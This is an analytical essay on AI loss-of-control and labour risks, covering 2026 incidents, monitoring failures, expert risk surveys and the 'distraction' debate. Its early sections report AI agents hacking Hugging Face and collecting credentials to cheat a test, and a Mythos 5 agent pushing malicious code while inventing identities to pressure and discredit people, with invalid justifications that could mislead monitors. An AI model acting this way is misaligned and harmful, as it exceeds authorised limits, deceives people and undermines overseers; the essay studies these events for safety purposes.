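Many headlines said the agents had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, rejected the word in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in *Scientific American*. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that its way out was to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, said "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals. He said breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

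Woodward is probably right about motive, but the definition of loss of control does not require malice, and the website agent described at the start had none. People have lost control if a system pursues an assigned goal by forbidden means and they cannot stop it, whether or not anyone calls it rogue. In the Hugging Face case, the doubtful condition is that people could not stop the agents, which depends on OpenAI's monitoring rather than on motive.

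Evidence published a month after Woodward spoke also makes his description harder to sustain. Some agents stopped working on the tasks OpenAI had set them and began to gain access and collect credentials that might be useful to the group. Others accepted almost certain failure on their own task to gather information about the scoring for the other agents. OpenAI had not asked them to do either. This behaviour resembles the instrumental goals discussed earlier, although the group was still trying to pass a test, and getting the scoring program would presumably have been enough for most of the agents.

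The agents' written reasoning shows that at least some had noticed the limits they were crossing. One noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, not on Hugging Face. A few refused to take part, and when one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the plan. But more than 90% of the 533 agents on the board during the main attack joined in. Between three and six considered telling a human, but none did.

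The investigators' numbers call for some caution, partly because OpenAI supplied the data and could redact the report, although METR took no payment and wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was cut. There were far too many transcripts for people to read, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. Its analysis repeatedly left out evidence and tended to reflect the point of view of whichever agent it covered. METR could not rule out that the analysis was deliberately false. Whether 600 or 800 agents joined this incident matters less for future ones than Greenblatt's conclusion that there are no good methods yet for overseeing large groups of agents.

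Another objection is that OpenAI was advertising. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the company's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The statement did emphasize the models' capabilities. But Hugging Face had reported the break-in before anyone connected it with OpenAI, so the objection applies to how OpenAI presented the incident, not to whether its account was true.

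### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
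| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over the software service, which had crashed | OpenAI closed the known gaps and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI also had a tool that might have caught the agents earlier. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, and other AI systems read that reasoning and flag dangerous plans. OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not these tests. It later ran its current monitors on the records and found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and software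 that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

The incident resulted partly from a deployment decision, even though OpenAI never meant to release the main model. The company chose to run persistent agents on tasks that might be impossible, with reduced safeguards and without its best monitors. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that the test appeared to be neither well contained nor well monitored. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, said that such tests had been normal for years and that what had changed was the power of the models. Both can be right, since precautions that were adequate for last year's models may be far too weak for more powerful ones.

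Monitoring alone might not have been enough. OpenAI tested its monitors on an attack it had already studied, which is easier than catching a new one. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the people who investigated it let the run continue. Firms therefore have to act on alarms as well as switch their safeguards on. Having too few people to check AI systems would make such a failure more likely, but OpenAI attributes this one to poor communication and misjudgement, not to job cuts.

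### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI's case began in the last week of July. AISI asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network, and ran the test 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

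In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer. The agent then used one of its false identities to discredit him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because somebody was vigilant.

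AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so they did not escape from anything. Its security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour of the alert. This incident is also a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues, but a milder one than OpenAI's.

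As Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out, the British case is more troubling in one respect, because Mythos 5 was a finished product of alignment training, unlike OpenAI's research prototype. The article also argues that powerful models will sooner or later get the opportunity to do such things, so people will have to rely on the models not taking it. AISI's set-up explains part of the behaviour, since in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed.

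Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute recreated the situation, with no real person at risk, to test a more charitable explanation, that the agent thought the people were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make attacks less common (AISI, 2026).

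These results weaken the excuse considerably. An employee who says a cash box looked like a stage prop has a defence only if he believed it was one, and here the model gave the opposite answer when asked. The comparison is limited, because a language model can give inconsistent answers without holding any settled belief. Whether the model believed its excuse makes no difference to the person affected by its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies. They warn that invalid justifications may make monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning could accept them.

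Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day in October, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, which is encouraging, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Signs of a test may have changed their behaviour, so it is unclear whether they would also attack less often outside one.

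Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. They happened during tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had been connected by mistake. The earliest case dates from January, and nobody noticed it until August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This suggests that such incidents are very rare relative to all the work agents do, although the search may have missed some, as Anthropic's first attempt missed the January case.

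### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and in August paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of the month. It now required monitors on all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they must pause the work. The agents took most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems in July, so a rule like this would have left ample time to stop them. OpenAI was also expanding training that rewards models for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely.

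Less than a month later, a research model again gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it reported that its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, and that it continually uses its strongest models to try to break the containment so that engineers can repair it. A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

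These controls deal with most of what went wrong in July. The second pause shows a company accepting delay after a much smaller failure than the one that led to the first, but it also shows that the August measures did not hold for long. Halting in 35 seconds is much better than not knowing about a problem for 11 days, but it depends on someone giving the order, and nobody did on 27 June. OpenAI also set these rules itself. In *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), the American security think tank CNAS expects further incidents because capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to control them.

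### Why the risk of catastrophe was still low

Even after these incidents, independent assessors did not rate the danger of a catastrophe as high. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at doing harm unnoticed, and that undetected severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had indeed been low in July.

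The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

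Safety that depends on AI's limited capabilities lasts only until those capabilities grow, and AI companies are working as fast as they can to increase them. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that capabilities and propensities will change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much fuller access to the company's data, again judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. This review covered the risk from AI that speeds up AI research, and METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If they had, limited capabilities may provide protection for less time than past progress would suggest.

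The July agents' behaviour fits METR's explanation. Bengio and colleagues hold that loss of control requires capability, propensity and opportunity. OpenAI and AISI provided the opportunity, and the agents repeatedly broke limits to finish a task, though cheating on a test is far from seeking power over people. The agents also duplicated work, blocked each other's programs, misunderstood how they would be scored and lost all their coordinators in one night. Acemoglu would call this distorted intelligence, but more capable agents might make fewer of these mistakes.

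The losses of control so far have therefore been brief and recoverable. How reassuring that is depends on whether monitoring, containment and alignment training improve at least as fast as the agents do. Someone who expects them to keep up can see the July incidents as lessons that two organisations learned quickly and with little harm. Someone who doubts it may worry that the largest known attack by AI agents was weakened mostly by a process that nobody had started for that purpose.

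## What experts estimate for each risk

The July attacks did little lasting damage, and cost-cutting has so far done only modest harm. Few forecasters have used the same scale to estimate how likely each danger is to become much worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) does this for 24 risks, using estimates from 272 experts in 37 countries. On average, the experts thought inequality and unemployment were slightly more likely than misaligned AI to cause catastrophic harm, but the gap is too small to show which is more likely.

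### Three rounds and two scenarios

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. In September 2025 the experts gave their first estimates and could add written reasons. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers, read the reasons and could change their estimates. They did the same in November, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds.

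Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons can clear up misunderstandings. However, the questionnaire automatically filled in each expert's previous answers, so experts who kept the same answer until November may have been convinced of it or may only have been short of time.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. For example, putting 60 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic" meant a 10% chance of catastrophe. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments take no further measures against AI's risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce those risks.

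Two of the 24 risks come close to the two fears, but neither matches exactly. "Inequality and unemployment" covers the inequality that AI causes by automating jobs, making them worse or leaving workers dependent on exploitative employers. "AI misalignment" covers systems that act against human goals or values, especially those of their designers or users. This is broader than loss of control, because a misaligned system may be easy to switch off. One expert's example of misalignment was a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database.

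### Two similar estimates

The table shows the average estimated chance of catastrophe from these two risks and four others, and how many experts said they knew each field.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
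| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Inequality and unemployment | probably 11–19% | 11% | 66 |

The range for inequality and unemployment is an inference. Saeri and colleagues list misalignment, whose estimate fell by 8 points, among the risks with the largest falls, so the estimate for inequality and unemployment probably fell by at most 8 points. Without new mitigations, either risk could have had the higher estimate.

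With mitigations, inequality and unemployment lead by 2 points, 11% to 9%, which is well within the margin of error. Estimates for false information from 71 experts averaged 12.8%, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. The 11% estimate came from 66 experts and is unlikely to be much more precise, so it can't be reliably distinguished from 9%. These intervals also show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and all of those experts could be wrong in the same direction.

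Experts thought mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from misalignment almost in half. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may consider such risks easier to reduce or know of measures already under way, or that a high estimate has further to fall. They add that guardrails on AI models may do little about structural problems such as the replacement of human labour. Those problems may also require labour protections and competition policy.

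The description of the mitigations was so brief that experts could imagine very different policies. One expert wrote that much of the reduction in misalignment risk would come from slowing AI down and forcing laboratories to adopt basic security. Slower progress would also give workers more time to adapt, so anyone who assumed a slowdown when rating misalignment should have assumed one when rating unemployment. But an expert who rated only unemployment might have pictured a modest retraining scheme. These differences may explain part of the 2-point gap.

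### What counts as a catastrophe

In the study, an outcome was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused at least $100 billion of financial loss, or did comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. One expert objected that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the lost wages would count as a catastrophe even if society flourished. The category has no upper limit, so it also includes human extinction.

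The 11% is therefore less alarming than it sounds. Economists usually forecast how many jobs AI will displace rather than the chance of a catastrophe, but their figures show how low the threshold is. Goldman Sachs, in the forecast described earlier, estimates that AI will displace up to 9% of American workers, or about 14 million people. If each earned $50,000 a year and found an equally good job after eight weeks, together they would lose about $108 billion, a serious but recoverable disruption. If they were out of work for a year, they would lose $700 billion, and many might never recover their old pay.

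It is also unclear whether experts subtracted other people's gains from the losses they estimated. In the earlier example of so-so automation, a worker lost $30,000 a year, her employer saved $3,000 and the AI's supplier received $27,000. An expert who subtracted those gains from her lost wages would count no net loss. A power cut caused by an AI system would benefit far fewer people.

The misalignment category, too, includes disasters that people could recover from. A loss of $100 billion is about 70 times the damage at which Stix and colleagues call a loss of control "bounded", but only a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The 17% average is therefore not an estimate of the chance of losing control permanently.

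Some experts may have used the wrong threshold. After a trial with six experts, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Yet the threshold appears as $20 billion a year in the published comments on cyberattacks and scams. Anyone who used that figure would have given estimates that were too high.

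The scale could also have lowered the estimates for unemployment. It listed ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, but not loss of work, so experts had to express lost jobs as one of the listed harms. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the threshold than a gradual social change.

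News reports did not always make the definition clear. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened in July with one-in-five odds that AI would acquire dangerous weapons skills or do mass harm "that could kill millions", although the definition the experts used did not require any deaths.

The definition also affects how urgently governments should act. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, says that risks of this size "would be treated as intolerable" in nuclear power or aviation. The comparison is fair for an accident that kills a million people, but weaker for a loss of $100 billion. An ordinary recession can cost more than that, and governments try to soften recessions without expecting to prevent them all.

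### Who rated each risk

The experts gave probabilities only for risks in their own field, so the groups that rated misalignment and unemployment were largely different. People who study a danger often worry about it more than others do, which probably raised both estimates. If misalignment researchers are the more worried group, neutral judges would put inequality and unemployment further ahead of misalignment.

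The survey may also have attracted people who were unusually worried about AI. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. Only nine participants said they worked at a leading AI company, so the averages mostly reflect the views of people without access to unreleased models.

All 272 experts answered the question of which three risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%). Neither misalignment nor inequality and unemployment reached the top five, so at most about 22% chose each. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives 18% for misalignment, but that figure may be unreliable because the article contradicts the study by naming fraud as the leading concern.

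Averages can also hide deep disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, and disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. Some thought misalignment implausible with today's AI designs. If one expert in five put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at 65% and the other four put it at 5%, the average would be 17%, a figure none of them believed and more than three times what most of them estimated.

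### Risks that belong to both fears

The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception, hacking or designing weapons. Saeri and colleagues define this risk to include harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and unintended failures. The 21.5% therefore includes both loss of control and misuse, but the study does not separate the two.

Experts put power centralisation at 18.0%. The term means the concentration of wealth and power among those who own or have access to powerful AI. Firms that replace staff and pass the savings to shareholders contribute to it, and so would a government that used AI to entrench itself. One expert argued that it is hard to prevent because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

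The ranking can reverse depending on how each risk is defined. The figure for harm from cost-cutting is 18.0% if it includes all concentration of wealth. That is higher than the 17% for misalignment, but lower than the 21.5% for loss of control if that includes all dangerous capabilities. The survey's separate category for loss of human agency, which covers people handing key decisions to AI, is closer than misalignment is to gradual disempowerment.

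Adding up the risks related to each fear doesn't fix the problem either. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers warn that the categories overlap and the estimates are not independent. For example, a misaligned agent that hacked a power grid could count under both misalignment and dangerous capabilities. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but it would be only 10% if all 18 were descriptions of the same disaster.

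The experts also rated a possible cause of both harms, "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between AI developers or states that increases the risk that they release unsafe systems. According to Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, the researcher Peter Slattery called it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". The definition did not include competition between the firms that buy AI, which drives the layoff trap.

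Experts expected mitigations to reduce the danger from competitive dynamics by 10 points, one of the largest falls in the study. One expert suggested that developers could form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it. Members would have a reason to insist on safeguards because they would help pay for each other's accidents, but the scheme would not address competition between states.

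### Extinction and the gap between specialists and forecasters

Extinction is a much higher threshold. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The AI specialists estimated roughly a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century, which is the figure Saeri and colleagues cite, while the superforecasters estimated about 0.4%. The two groups exchanged arguments for four months, but neither changed the other's views much.

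Tournament participants also estimated the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2030. The superforecasters put it at 0.01% and the specialists at 0.35%. The Delphi experts' 17% for misalignment, with almost the same deadline, is nearly 50 times the specialists' figure. AI advanced considerably between the two exercises, and they involved different people, but much of the gap must come from the different thresholds, since a loss of $100 billion is far easier to cause than 800 million deaths.

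The estimates also depend heavily on the deadline. The specialists thought extinction by 2100 was more than eight times as likely as the smaller disaster by 2030. They placed most of the danger after the five years that the Delphi study covers.

Neither group's estimates are clearly more reliable. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years, so their record is weak evidence that they can predict extinction. Specialists know more about how AI systems fail, but many chose the field because they were worried about the danger. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be less accurate than trained forecasters. They add that the experts' averages broadly agree with forecasting websites to within an order of magnitude, but this is a loose standard, since a website's 2% would count as agreeing with the experts' 17%.

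If trained forecasters lowered both Delphi estimates by the same proportion, the order would not change. They might lower the one for misalignment more, because catastrophic misalignment, unlike unemployment, has no precedent. The specialists' estimate of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Dividing only the 9% for misalignment by eight gives about 1%, far below the 11% for inequality and unemployment. This calculation is speculative, but it suggests that the two Delphi estimates are close because the respondents study AI risk.

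The Delphi experts finished answering eight months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Some might now raise their estimates for misalignment. Others might point to METR's judgement that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, or to the American unemployment rate, which is still 4%. A single survey cannot show how people respond to such evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now questions the same experts repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says this may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise and identify who responds best to new evidence. It also says that AI researchers have consistently shifted towards earlier dates for human-level AI. If that shift is justified, a five-year forecast made today should give both risks a higher probability than one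 made a few years ago.

### How the ranking depends on the question

The Delphi study only weakly supports the judgement that loss of control is the less likely harm. The support is strongest when the threshold is financial and governments take modest precautions. Even then, the gap is only 2 points, and the two estimates come from different groups of experts.

The case for this judgement is stronger when the threshold for harm is lower. The expert who described the million engineers also noted that if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year lost a year's work, the damage would be well over $1 million, which counts as "substantial" on the scale. Harm of that size from cost-cutting is close to certain. Misaligned agents have also caused damage, but it has affected far fewer people.

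If the threshold for harm is set higher, loss of control probably becomes the more likely of the two risks. Unemployment can shorten lives, but it would kill a million people by 2030 only if job losses were vast and governments left people without food or medical care. An AI system that disabled hospitals and power grids could kill that many much more directly. Cost-cutting could cause extinction only through some further step, such as the gradual loss of human influence, which few people expect to be complete by 2030.

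Extending the deadline raises both estimates, but it is hard to say which would rise more. The most dangerous AI systems may not exist until the 2030s, which is why the specialists in the tournament saw much more danger by 2100. But large-scale job losses may also come later, if firms wait for a recession to replace staff or need years to reorganise around AI.

Governments and companies have the most influence over whether the assumption about mitigation holds. Experts thought pragmatic measures would reduce the risk from misalignment by about 8 points. Without those measures, misalignment could be at least as likely as inequality and unemployment to cause a catastrophe. Anyone who cites this study to call loss of control the less likely danger is therefore assuming that people will work to prevent it.

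## Whether concern about one risk crowds out the other

Since 2023, critics have argued that talk of AI escaping human control draws attention, money or regulation away from the harm that firms are already doing to people with AI, and that AI companies benefit. If this "distraction argument" is right, someone who takes loss of control seriously might still have reason to say less about it in public.

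The argument combines at least four claims. People who hear about extinction may worry less about jobs. Newspapers may run fewer stories about layoffs, foundations may give less to groups that help workers, and legislators may write rules for future AI systems but not for current ones. Any of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose a newspaper's only technology reporter writes 40 stories a year, and ten stories about AI takeover replace ten about layoffs. Her readers will know less about layoffs, but they may be just as worried about them.

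Britain's House of Lords said that fears of human extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords considered catastrophic risks less likely than near-term ones but did not rule them out.

### The argument in two premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether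 it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT's success may be a simpler explanation for this than researchers' warnings, since it could have attracted investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. Executives have also dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

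Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", but they concede that some trade-offs may exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so they are not all neutral, but readers can check their reasoning.

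Their evidence is strongest on law and weakest on media and funding. They cite 2023 data showing that online searches related to AI ethics grew or held steady and that foundations kept funding organisations in the field. But interest in almost everything about AI rose that year, so interest in AI ethics might have grown faster without the warnings about extinction. The criticism would also hold if only one of the four effects were real. They accept that a company could distract people from current harms by talking only about future systems and playing down present ones.

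### Three experiments with headlines

The claim about public concern is easier to test, because researchers can show some people warnings and compare their views with those of people who saw none. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments of this kind, with 10,800 participants in total, each of whom took part in only one. The first, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, involved 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, involved 4,800 Americans.

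The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions: one group read about existential risks, one about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

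Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

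| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
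| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Warnings about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are also positive, though only one is statistically reliable. If anything, the warnings made people slightly more concerned about present harms.

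The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which the distraction argument predicts and which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3, which was larger and had participants rate every statement rather than one per category as in Study 2, found a small rise. A rough calculation from Study 3's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The Study 2 result may therefore be due to chance, which would not be surprising given that Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses.

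In every group, participants considered AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. That is odd if they were picturing human extinction, and may mean that a ten-point scale is too narrow to show how much worse they thought extinction would be.

The University of Zurich's announcement of the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, includes a picture caption saying that people fear for their jobs more than for their survival. The experiments support this only loosely. Job losses were among the immediate harms that worried people most, but the table combines the results for job losses with those for bias and misinformation.

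### What a few headlines cannot show

A participant who rates each risk separately can raise one rating without lowering another. Time and money are limited, so spending them on one risk leaves less for the other. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks or to support a petition for responsible AI, but they based their test of the distraction argument on the separate ratings.

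Reading five headlines takes a few minutes and cannot reproduce the effect of months of coverage. Participants in 2024 also had not heard of AI agents breaking into a real company, and warnings that refer to such an event might affect people more.

Experiments on individuals cannot show what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, makes this point about the Zurich study. It accepts that the results count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but considers the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention unresolved. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

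### An evening at Harvard and a packet of articles

Two studies from 2026 gave participants more than headlines. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March where Soares presented the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35 and raised some counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

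Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

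Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey also had no comparison group. The share who thought AI extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but the question placed it "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so nobody had to rank it above anything else. The survey had no questions about jobs or other present harms. The results are therefore evidence that an hour of argument can affect newcomers' views on extinction, but not that anyone came to care less about layoffs.

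*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured views on both control and the replacement of workers. The study tested a common criticism of writing about AI, that describing how a model "thinks" may make a rogue machine easier to imagine and hide the company that built and sold the model. American participants received seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, in versions with and without such wording.

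The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of control, responsibility for harm and the replacement of human work. The evidence on the other outcome was inconclusive. Small effects could still build up over years of reading.

A separate group of 97 people read a packet of articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. The researchers reported the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. A Bayes factor of 7 for "no change" means the data are seven times as likely if views stayed the same as if they changed.

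| View | Result after reading the "Doomsday" packet | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | More negative | 147,324 for change |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | Less confident | 37 for change |
| Whether AI will replace human work | No clear change | 7 for no change |
| Developers' responsibility for harm | No clear change | 3 for no change |
| Loss of human control | Inconclusive | |

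The result on work is some evidence against the distraction argument, since people who read about catastrophe were no less likely to expect AI to replace human work. But the questions were about things like whether AI would match doctors and teachers, and whether participants would prefer AI to human ones. Someone can expect AI to match teachers without worrying about teachers' pay.

The inconclusive result on control is surprising, given that participants had read several pages of warnings. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which could have hidden a change or created the appearance of one. The result on safety testing has the same weakness, but the result on work does not, because those questions were the same both times.

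If the finding on safety testing is correct, it is bad for companies that hope to benefit from warnings about extinction, because they depend on customers and governments trusting their tests. Contrary to what critics might have expected, the packet also did not noticeably shift blame away from developers, though a Bayes factor of 3 is fairly weak evidence.

### Attention in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections in November 2026 offer a rougher test of the claim about politics. They took place two months after Coxon's resignation set off a surge of attention to the risk of extinction. If that attention had crowded out other concerns, we would expect candidates to have said little about present harms.

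Instead, candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses from AI, children's safety with chatbots, and rising electricity bills that voters associated with data centres, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It reports that Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024.

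In Tech Oversight's count for 2026, the most common theme was that technology companies and data centres raised the cost of living or had bought influence in Washington. Some candidates also warned of AI's dangers. Tech Oversight campaigns on these issues and wants Democrats to keep using them. Its listed search terms included "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", but none specific to layoffs or loss of control, so the count is poor evidence of which of these two risks received more attention.

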